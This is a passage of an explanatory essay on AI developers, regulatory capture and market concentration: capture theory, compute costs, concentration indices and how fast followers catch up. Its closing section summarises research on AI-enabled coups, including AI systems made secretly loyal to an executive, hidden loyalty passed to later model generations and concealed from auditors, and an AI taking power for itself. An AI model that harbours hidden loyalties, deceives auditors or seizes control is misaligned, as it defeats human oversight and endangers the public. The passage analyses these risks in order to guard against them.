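# Concentration of power among AI developers, and whether regulation can entrench the leading firms

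## What regulatory capture and concentration of power mean

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and some of them ask governments to regulate the technology. Concentration of power here means that those few companies come to control AI and, with it, gain some control over governments. Regulatory capture means that regulation serves the regulated industry at the public's expense because of the industry's influence. Critics often connect the two ideas by accusing the leading AI companies of wanting rules in order to stop others from rising the way they did.

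A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, by processing huge amounts of data on thousands of specialised chips. The developer then tests the model and sells access to it through its own app or through an interface that other businesses use to build products. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, come from Chinese companies and are some months behind.

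These companies say they want rules because advanced AI could do great harm. A developer that believes this and spends time and money on precautions risks losing ground to a competitor that skips them, so it has good reason to want a law that binds both. (Anthropic made its own proposals in 2026.) But such a law may hurt the competitor more, which raises suspicion about the developer's motives. The law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that dominant technology companies often promote standards modelled on their own internal practices, knowing that rivals with fewer resources will struggle to comply. Columnists on the left and the right raised similar worries within a week of each other in September 2026. Timothy Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wanted regulation but warned against leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI,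 and Timothy Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, called big business "the father of the regulations".

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have very rarely lobbied for protection against competitors in recent decades, which gives some reason to doubt that AI developers will. The paper opposes a central AI regulator partly because other groups whose livelihoods AI threatens, such as lawyers, schools, hospitals and media companies, would lobby the regulator too.

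### Economic power and political power

Economic power is control over prices, over the inputs competitors need, and over who gets access to a product. A frontier developer has some economic power if it can raise its prices without losing most of its customers, if it has tied up chips or data centres that others want, or if it can cut off a business that depends on its model. Political power is control over what the state does or can do. A company exercises it when its lobbying changes a law. It also has political power, less visibly, when a government depends so heavily on the company's systems that some policies are no longer practical.

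A company can have a lot of market power without having much political influence. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler observed that a firm's influence on price in an unregulated market is roughly proportional to its share of output. Political decisions also depend on votes and allies, so small firms have more influence over them than they would have in the market. His example was the American quota on oil imports, which gave the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed each day and the largest only 3.8 per cent. An AI law would therefore not necessarily favour the biggest developers just because of their size.

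### From Stigler's theory to a stricter test

The same article is the usual starting point for theories of capture. Stigler asked what an industry would want from the state's power to coerce, which no private citizen has. He thought an industry would usually do better to have the state keep new firms out than to take a subsidy, because new firms would enter the industry and share the money. He therefore hypothesized that every industry or occupation with enough political power will try to control entry. It may also seek help against substitute products, and officially fixed prices. One of his main examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that then regulated airlines, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

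Stigler argued that voters would reject most such arrangements in a direct and informed vote, but that no such vote is held. Each rule does little harm to the individual voter, so learning about it is not worth the effort. The industry has a great deal at stake and can offer political parties the votes and resources they need. His thesis was that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit.

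Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. His evidence was also much weaker than his thesis required. For eleven occupations, he tested whether American states had introduced licensing earlier where the occupation was larger and more concentrated in cities. Nine of the 22 coefficients were statistically significant, all in the direction he expected, but he acknowledged that the results were not robust. An anniversary essay in ProMarket, an online magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, puts overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

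There is a worse problem than thin data. In a later note Stigler advised economists to deduce the true purpose of a law from its actual effects: find out who gained, and you know whom the law was for. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that this method can hardly fail. Every regulation moves money from some people to others, so a search for winners will always turn some up. (They credit the point to another economist, Roger Noll.)

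Writers use the word "capture" for quite different things. Dickinson takes a broad and a narrow definition from *Regulatory Capture*, Dal Bó's 2006 review of the research. Broadly, capture is any process by which special interests affect what the state does. Narrowly, it is the process by which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them. Dal Bó reviews several channels of capture, including lobbying with information, coercive pressure, and the revolving door, through which people move between jobs in an agency and jobs in the industry. For AI, the broad definition is too broad, since it would cover a company that persuaded a ministry to correct a drafting error. The narrow definition leaves out legislatures, where much of the argument over AI takes place.

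Carpenter and Moss offer something more usable. On their definition, capture occurs when the industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. This can happen in the law itself or in its application, so the definition would also take in Carney's complaint about firms that father the rules. Anyone who alleges capture has to do three things:

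- say what the public interest is, in a form that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy shifted away from it and toward the industry's interest;
- show that the industry meant this to happen, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Evidence of motive alone doesn't establish regulatory capture. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to share the railroads' view as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows what one man with a stake in the matter predicted and is not direct evidence of what the commission did.

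Showing that a decision benefited existing firms isn't enough to prove capture either. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to expand the broadcast spectrum. This benefited existing stations, and later writers attributed the decision to their quiet influence. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of the same book, that a re-examination found essentially no evidence for this. Every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision.

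This standard is hard to meet, and Carpenter and Moss grant that it may miss real cases. Even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, which they consider the closest American case to a full demonstration of capture, there is not enough proof that the airlines caused the policy. Failure to prove capture is therefore weak evidence that it did not happen. Looser methods can count cases that are not capture. AIAL's 2026 study *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* found 249 cases fitting "capture patterns" in 100 articles about AI policy, but under the stricter standard those are only leads to investigate.

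The public interest is probably the hardest item on the list for AI. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests reading it from the statutes Congress has passed. This works well for detecting when an agency has strayed from its statute, but it helps much less when people disagree about which statute to pass. In that case, anyone alleging capture has to say openly how much competition a given amount of safety is worth.

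Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter distinguish weak from strong capture by a rule's net benefit, B − K − C, where B is the rule's benefits, K its costs, and C the further loss that capture causes. Capture is weak if the net benefit stays above η, the smallest net benefit that would justify having the rule, and strong if it falls below. Suppose η is zero and a rule has benefits of 100 and costs of 40. Capture that wastes 30 leaves the public worse off than it should be but still better off than with no rule. Capture that wastes 70 makes the rule worse than nothing. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, which matters because weak capture is a reason to repair a rule rather than repeal it.

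Firms can also use their influence to block, weaken or remove regulation that the public interest calls for. Moss and Carpenter call this corrosive or deregulatory capture, and they think it is probably now much more common than efforts to expand regulation. Repealing rules would not fix this kind of capture. The experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* worried mainly about AI rules that were missing, weak or lopsided.

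### Bootleggers and Baptists

Most rules have more than one kind of supporter. The best-known account of this is *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 essay by Bruce Yandle, who joined a federal council on wages and prices in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He found that many of the regulators he had expected to teach economics already knew quite a bit. He was more surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose the costly rules, and that some were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of them.

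Yandle explained this by analogy with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for such laws because they disapprove of drink. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close that day. The regulators are content too, since the law is easy to administer. Yandle thought efforts to win favours from the state succeed best when there is a real public concern to address and the "solution" happens to move money toward an organised group.

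R Street, an American think tank, has applied the idea to AI, with advocates of AI safety as the Baptists. The analogy is useful but has limits. Yandle's two groups are different people, whereas a frontier developer may employ both researchers who fear its product and executives who would like fewer competitors, and one person can have both motives. The analogy also explains only why a rule attracts support, not whether it works, since Sunday closing could reduce drunkenness even if bootleggers profit from it.

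### Four claims inside one charge

To say that an AI company is pulling up the ladder is to make four claims at once:

1. The firm wants protection from competitors.
2. The firm influenced the rule.
3. The rule burdens entrants (firms trying to start competing, or to reach the top tier) more than incumbents (the established ones).
4. The public loses on balance.

A rule can burden small firms more than large ones without any regulatory capture, and it can still do more good than harm. In an invented case, a country makes every company that trains a large model buy an outside safety test for $10 million. Halden, the biggest developer, spends $10 billion a year, and Pico, a newcomer, spends $50 million. The test takes a thousandth of Halden's budget and a fifth of Pico's. The rule would burden Pico more even if Halden had never heard of the bill, and even if the test prevented an accident far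 costlier than anything Pico's customers would have saved.

Suppose Halden's executives write to each other that the test will put Pico out of business. They clearly want protection from competition. But if the legislature ignores them and pays for small firms' testing, and the tests work, then the emails are the accuser's only evidence of capture.

Or suppose that Halden's founder sincerely worries about what her models might do, and that her testimony wins the deciding vote. If the state pays Pico's bill and the tests catch dangerous models, she has influenced the rule, but the rest of the charge is false. If the state doesn't pay, Pico owes the same $10 million it would have owed if her motives had been cynical. And if the tests turn out to catch nothing, the public has lost as well, even though she was honest.

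Public loss can also occur by itself. Even if Halden had fought the bill and failed to stop it, and the government charged each firm in proportion to its budget, the test could still waste everybody's money.

Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, argues that a rule may do good on balance and still damage competition. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises two real examples he gives. American law requires companies to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, and large firms can bear the expense far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the business. An incumbent may have sought a rule for its own advantage even if it pays the costs too, since a firm can gain by raising its rivals' costs along with its own.

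Capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense covers only some of these cases. It requires that the industry knowingly pushed policy away from the public interest, so Halden's honest founder would not be guilty of it even if her rule ruined Pico without benefiting the public. Capture also does not require harm to entrants. If Halden had persuaded the legislature to replace the test with a questionnaire that Halden knew was useless, that would have been capture, even though Pico would have saved its $10 million, because the public would have had no protection.

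## Why so few companies build the most capable models

Pico, the newcomer in the invented example, would struggle to catch up with Halden even in a country with no AI laws. Most of the money for a leading model has to be spent before the company sells anything, and the amount hardly depends on how many customers it gets. Economists call this a fixed cost, and the more customers a developer has, the less it adds to the average cost of each one. Suppose a model costs $5 billion to develop and $100 a year per customer to run. A developer with 50 million customers spends an average of $200 on each. A developer with 5 million spends $1,100 on each for the same model, and can't match its rival's price without losing money. Legal compliance adds to the fixed cost, which would be huge even without it.

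### What a frontier model costs

The most visible part of F is the final training run, the long computation that produces the model a company releases. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, modelled the hardware and energy costs of these runs and found that they had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, and 3.5 times a year since 2020, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The same paper, relying partly on a consultancy, puts the cost of a 2026 training programme in the hundreds of millions of dollars and that of a late-2027 model at $1 billion to $3 billion. The scenario analysis in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) gives a higher figure of about $1.5 billion for a run in 2026, rising to $18 billion by 2030, or $38 billion if memory chips stay scarce. Both 2030 figures depend on the assumption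 that developers keep using 2.5 times as much computation each year.

The final training run is also a small part of the cost. OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of it went on the final runs for released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and basic research. The headline figures therefore understate the cost of reaching the frontier. Followers can spend less, because a company that learns which experiments worked can skip many of the ones that didn't.

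Anthropic's accounts, which it published in October 2026 when it applied to sell shares to the public, show how fast these costs grow. The company spent $8.945 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

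For a while, Anthropic's revenue grew even faster than its spending on compute. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company took in less than 70 cents for each dollar of compute in the last quarter of 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. This could be because more customers were sharing a fixed cost, but higher prices or slower growth in research spending would have the same effect. The figure then fell to roughly $1.70 in the third quarter, based on the revenue of $16.8 billion given in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A developer benefits from spreading fixed costs over more customers only as long as it doesn't have to spend the savings on staying ahead.

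### Chips, electricity and cloud companies

Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion up front, but an entrant can rent computing capacity instead. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At the end of 2025, OpenAI used computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip), Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These are median estimates with wide margins, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

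These five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at that time, and OpenAI and Anthropic only 15 to 20 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That left plenty of chips that an entrant might have rented. But if the top two started with 20 per cent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, their share would grow by a third each year and pass 80 per cent within five years. Epoch AI offers this only as a naive illustration, because neither growth rate is certain to continue. There are already signs that chips are becoming scarcer, though. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause.

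Electricity may be harder to get than chips. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, reports that a typical new American power plant waits about five years for a grid connection, up from less than two in 2008. New transmission lines can take four to eight years to build. A company that secured its power early therefore has a lead that a richer rival can't easily overcome by spending more.

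Anthropic gets most of its compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also invest in Anthropic, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could put their own needs first, and could learn things about its business that help them compete (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). In a 2025 report, US Federal Trade Commission staff worried that partnerships of this kind could affect other developers' access to computing power and engineers, make it harder for a developer to change cloud company, and give the cloud company sensitive information about its partner. Without such partners, though, Anthropic would have had to build data centres before it had much revenue, so the partnerships have probably also helped a competitor to Google and Microsoft survive.

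An entrant can hardly match the size of the contracts. Tully counts seven infrastructure agreements worth $630 billion, 70 per cent of which Anthropic can't cancel. (Totals vary with what one includes. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives at least $475 billion for cloud services alone and up to $750 billion with chip leases.) Suppliers will usually prefer to build for a customer who can promise that much money.

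### How concentrated the industry is

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which squares each firm's percentage market share and adds the results. If four firms have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market, the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Squaring gives large shares extra weight, so four equal firms would score only 2,500. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, about 3.3 in the example. American agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

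Akimitsu calculated or collected the index for each layer of the AI supply chain as of July 2026, and found that it rises steeply as one moves upstream, from the finished model toward the equipment and raw materials behind it:

| Layer | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models, on one platform | 19% (largest company) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 |
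| Chip design software | 74% (three companies) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest company) | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |
| Gallium | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

High-bandwidth memory sits next to an AI chip and feeds it data. Packaging joins the two into a working component, and the lithography machines print the finest circuits. For AI chips, Akimitsu gives only the largest supplier's share, 86 per cent, which alone puts the index at at least about 7,400. The gallium score treats each country as one firm, so it measures China's hold over the metal, not competition between Chinese producers.

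These upstream monopolies only partly explain why there are few frontier developers. ASML's monopoly limits how quickly the world can make more chips, and while chips are scarce, the developers who can sign the biggest contracts get them first. But ASML doesn't train frontier models and has no obvious reason to prefer OpenAI to a newcomer. A supplier that also sells its own models, as Google does, is more worrying because it can gain by cutting off a rival (economists call this foreclosure). Google makes AI chips, rents them out and builds models with them.

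Akimitsu concludes that the debate about competition in AI focuses on the wrong layer, because models are the least concentrated. His index for models can't support that conclusion because it comes from OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to many companies' models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) warns that such figures mislead, since most people who use Anthropic's Claude probably don't reach it through OpenRouter. Chinese developers' models accounted for about 66 per cent of the use on OpenRouter in July 2026, but China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI.

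Measuring revenue instead of traffic on one website could make a market that looks fragmented look highly concentrated. If those eight companies were the whole market, and OpenAI and Anthropic earned equal amounts, each would have about 45 per cent of revenue and the HHI would exceed 4,100. This isn't an estimate for the real market, because it leaves out Google and every other seller.

Akimitsu gives a second, even lower figure for the model layer, about 490 in 2025, based on how many models each organisation released. The sample has 164 models for that year, and a minor release counts as much as the most capable model. Grouping the same data by developers' nationality gives a much higher index, about 5,500 for 2026 (counting models released up to July), because nearly all the developers are American or Chinese.

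Even an accurate index wouldn't show how much market power the leaders have. Concentration can also rise because efficient firms win customers, as Akimitsu acknowledges, citing the economist Carl Shapiro. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), which Akimitsu calls the most rigorous economic work on the subject, Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra look instead at the costs of building models. They find economies of scale and scope in compute, data and talent, which tend to concentrate the market whatever today's shares may be. An economy of scope means the same spending supports several products, as when one model can write software, summarise contracts and answer medical questions. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority likewise treated compute as a barrier to entry in its 2023 review of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build.

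### Researchers, users and automated research

Staff are expensive too, accounting for 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing the models in Epoch AI's 2024 study of training costs. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. Epoch AI estimates that the American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. But some researchers move from OpenAI to smaller companies, such as France's Mistral, and take what they know with them.

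The evidence about user data is much thinner. A commentary from the R Street Institute describes a loop in which a company that knows more about its users serves them better, attracts more users and so gets more data. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, argue that companies that already have market power are best placed to profit from information, because anyone can copy it almost for free. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is backed by a measurement of how much a model improves when it has more users. Copying also hurts the leaders, because competitors can train on their models' answers. Distribution is probably the more certain advantage. OpenAI already serves around a billion people, and Pico would first have to get their attention even if its model were better.

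AI that speeds up AI research could matter more than any of this. Suppose two developers have equally good researchers, but the leader's model makes its staff twice as productive while the follower's model makes its staff only one and a half times as productive. The leader then gets a third more research done each year, and its next model may increase the difference. A small lead could grow this way without any extra chips. (If the leader sells its best model, the follower can use it too, so the effect is strongest when the leader keeps that model to itself.)

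In April 2026 Epoch AI thought these gains were noticeable at most, but expected them to become much larger within a few years. By October, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. But researchers' use of AI can grow much faster than their discoveries. Still, Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that AI-driven AI research is the company's core business plan, and Anthropic as warning there that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

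### How followers keep up

Companies with less compute have so far mostly stayed within a year of the leaders rather than falling further and further behind, which suggests that these advantages are not overwhelming. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many benchmark scores. The gap is wider for some skills. In October 2026 it was six to seven months for finding and exploiting security flaws in software, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Britain's government AI institute had put it at four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

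Followers have not overtaken the leaders, though. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. There is also no clear sign that open-weight models are catching up. Epoch AI estimated their average lag at about three months in October 2025 and slightly more in 2026.

Followers can stay this close because knowing that a method works saves them much of the effort of finding that out themselves. In 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering. Several other developers produced reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, describes a cycle in which a leading developer pulls ahead with a breakthrough, then the others work out what it did and close the gap.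 If this is right, the average lag understates the leader's advantage, because the lead is longest just when a new ability is most valuable.

Followers can also train their models on the answers of a leader's model, which is called distillation. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 71.5 per cent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Models distilled from it scored 62.1 per cent with 32 billion parameters and 33.8 per cent with 1.5 billion. Partly from these results, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make a follower's compute several times more effective. That is a big help, but Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Distilled models may also do well on the tests their makers had in mind but worse on other tasks. And the leaders can restrict distillation by contract or by not selling their best models.

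Matching last year's best models keeps getting cheaper, even as building this year's gets more expensive. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, a developer could spend less than $10 million in 2026 to reproduce a model that cost tens of millions to train in 2023. Cheap imitation puts pressure on prices. A technology executive told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026).

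*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* describes a scenario in which the market splits in two. Open models serve most everyday uses at prices the leading firms can't match, and the leaders recover their costs from the minority of customers who need the most capable models. In that scenario, competition could be fierce in most of the market and almost absent at the top. The leaders would also be in danger if too few customers turned out to need the most capable models, since those customers would have to pay for increasingly expensive training runs.

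### Whether the lead is durable

The leaders' customers can leave fairly easily. About 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and Kahn reports that many contracts let them cut their use or leave with little or no notice. R Street's commentary reports that business users complain of high switching costs, but gives no figures. Switching probably takes some work, since a company may have to retest its software with a new model. Anthropic evidently doesn't think this is enough to keep its customers, because it now offers discounts to those who sign for several years. In June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, which is less than its revenue for that quarter and a small fraction of the hundreds of billions it owes for compute.

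The ranking at the top has also moved quickly. In August 2025 OpenAI's revenue was running at $13 billion a year and Anthropic's at $5 billion, according to Epoch AI (2025). By the end of March 2026 Anthropic's had reached $30 billion. In the third quarter Anthropic was the one losing ground to OpenAI, which Mowshowitz puts down partly to customers disliking several of its models. Chinese developers can surprise the leaders as well. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Axios reports, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's on key benchmarks. (Those benchmarks weren't specifically about cyber capabilities, so this doesn't show that Amodei was wrong.)

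Joining the leading group is much harder than changing places within it. Musk's xAI, which became part of SpaceX, built one of the world's largest AI data centres. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of that centre and part of a second one to Anthropic, for up to $15 billion a year. Even an owner with a vast supply of chips decided that renting some of them to a competitor was worth more than using them itself. Epoch AI sees the market consolidating around Anthropic and OpenAI, though it notes that Google is still competing and Meta is spending heavily to catch up.

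For now, the leading group's position looks fairly durable, at least while compute stays scarce and capability keeps depending on it, though no single company's lead looks secure. A large algorithmic breakthrough at a smaller developer could change this, as could a collapse in the revenue or financing that pays for the leaders' contracts. How much the group's position matters depends on how useful a few months' lead is. Someone who wants help with a letter loses almost nothing by using a model that is a few months old. A bank or government could lose a great deal by relying on that same model to defend itself against attackers who have the newest one.

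## How an economic lead could become political power

A lead of a few months in AI can bring a company money and customers, but not an army or votes in a legislature. The most common way to turn money into political power is to spend it on influence. In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), the economist Luigi Zingales argued that market power increases both a firm's ability to gain political power and its need to do so. A dominant firm has more money to spend on politics and more privileges to protect than a firm in a fiercely competitive market, so it spends some of its extra profit on influence and uses that influence to protect the profit. Zingales called this the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that came to rule Florence.

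The gains from such a circle can level off. Suppose each dollar of extra profit buys enough influence to secure another g dollars. If g is 0.5, then $1 billion of extra profit leads to another $500 million, then $250 million, and so on. The total never exceeds 1/(1 − g) times the original profit, or $2 billion. If g is 1 or more, the total keeps growing unless something outside the circle stops it. Zingales thought the outcome depends on conditions outside the market, such as independent courts, the press and campaign-finance law.

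Frontier developers don't fit this picture perfectly, because they spend so much of their revenue on computing power. But they can pay lobbyists with investors' money, and a government that relies on their models has reason to listen to them even before they make a profit. A commentary from AIER, an American free-market institute, objects that Zingales overlooked how a government can take control of companies without formally owning them. A president who can ruin a company may get what he wants from it even if its market share is large.

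### Coups that need few people

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe how one person or a small group might use AI to push aside elections, courts and armies, which Zingales's circle leaves in place even at its worst. They argue that rulers have always needed other people, and that this limits what rulers can do. Soldiers can refuse to fire, civil servants can resign, and employees can talk to journalists. If AI did all of their jobs, far fewer people could refuse.

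The AI they have in mind is better than the top human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and there could be a great deal of it. They start from a forecast that the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ calculations a second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI becomes as efficient as the brain, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies around the clock. (The range is so wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain really does.)

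The simplest danger is an AI workforce that openly obeys one person. In one scenario, an army under pressure from a rival power replaces soldiers with robots. It trains the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but gives no clear guidance on which comes first, so in some circumstances they will carry out illegal orders.

An AI system's loyalty to one person could also be secret. A chief executive might first replace the company's researchers with AI systems that obey only him, then order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, which would do the same to its successor. Eventually the company's AI would design weapons for the armed forces that carried the same hidden loyalty. Davidson and colleagues accept that this would have been very difficult at the time they wrote. Researchers had already trained models to hide their intentions, but the deception was basic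 and easy to discover, and it was hard to do the work without colleagues noticing.

Even without robots in the army, a few people might gain exclusive access to the most capable models. A developer may have good safety reasons to withhold a model that is very good at hacking. Its executives could still demand access for themselves, and once AI does the research, there may be no human researchers who also need access. The executives would then have better strategic advice and cyberweapons than anyone else. They could also more easily hide a model's loyalty to them, since outside auditors would have to look for it with weaker AI.

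Coup plotters might not need to control a whole army. Ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981, and 60 were enough in Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. A small force can succeed when the rest of the army doesn't intervene. But Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that coups are rare in established democracies, and neither country was one.

Much of Davidson and colleagues' argument depends on one developer getting far ahead. If several developers have comparable AI, an army can buy from more than one of them, and auditors can use one company's models to examine another's. Davidson and colleagues still consider the risk serious in that case, but significantly lower.

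Another doubtful assumption is that the AI would hand the country over after seizing it. A commenter in LessWrong's discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotter would have to trust the AI to take power with few humans available to control it, which would be an ideal opportunity for an AI with its own aims. Davidson and colleagues agree that such a coup might succeed only until the AI took over for itself. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but it should not reassure anyone else.

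### Who controls a developer

A chief executive can build a secretly loyal workforce only if nobody in the company can stop him. Anthropic set out who controls the company in its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. Public shareholders will have almost no control, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock.

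On almost everything else, the seven co-founders control 50.1 per cent of the vote through a single share held by their own company, so they would win even if every other shareholder voted against them. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, but this won't end their majority, because the votes are attached to that one share. Their control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though an amendment could change it.

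This makes it hard for investors to push Anthropic into taking more risks for profit. Investors also can't restrain the founders, so the trust and the directors it elects mainly have to do that. But voting rights don't determine who may use an unreleased model, or who checks what the chief executive asks it to do. These internal rules matter more than the shares for the coups described by Davidson and colleagues, who recommend security measures strong enough to bind senior executives.

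Formal control can also fail when staff won't accept it. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he returned within days, after nearly all the employees threatened to leave. Staff could use the same power to stop a chief executive, but they would lose it if the company no longer needed them.

### Whether a temporary lead could last

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) explain why a short lead might matter much more in future. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year worldwide, while AI's capacity for research is growing about 40-fold a year. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, better algorithms triple what each unit of computation can achieve each year, and improvements after training add roughly another factor of three. They argue that once AI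 does as much research as humans do, total research effort will grow much faster too, and the world could see a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

If AI fully automated AI research, a lead of the same number of months would be worth more. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that there is a 40 per cent chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months after automation. In that case, a developer four months behind the leader would face a gap as large as the one between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

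The follower would reach the same point four months later, unless the leader had used the time to stop it. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the leader could buy up more chips, lobby for restrictions on competitors, or sabotage their training runs. They also mention, without claiming it is plausible, that a company could outgrow the state. If Halden, the invented developer, produced 5 per cent of its country's output and grew by 50 per cent a year while the rest of the economy grew by 3 per cent, it would account for more than half of all output in about eight years. It could buy so much of the country that it became the government in practice, perhaps without ever breaking the law.

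Better software probably would not produce physical growth like this. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect slower progress in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. To keep growing by half every year, Halden would need mines, robot factories and new power stations, and connecting power stations to the grid is already slow. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, falling to less than $1 after mass production, but someone would have to build the factories first, which would give officials plenty of time to notice them and refuse permits.

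Physical bottlenecks offer less protection against hacking, propaganda or clever legal strategy, since a developer can do these with the computers it already has. Slow institutions could also add to the risk. If technology moved ten times faster, a five-year antitrust case would span as much technological change as a 50-year case does now. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted only 31 hours at that pace. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, the Americans would probably have taken a much riskier course.

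Rivals have mostly kept up so far, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. In the data they use, only four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, but more than twenty have done so since. They add that low-cost imitation, theft of models and rising profits could all bring in more developers, though they think the forces pushing toward fewer developers are stronger. This record is reassuring about leads under present conditions, but it is much weaker evidence about a world in which AI has fully automated AI research and the leader no longer sells its best models.

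### If states no longer need their citizens' work

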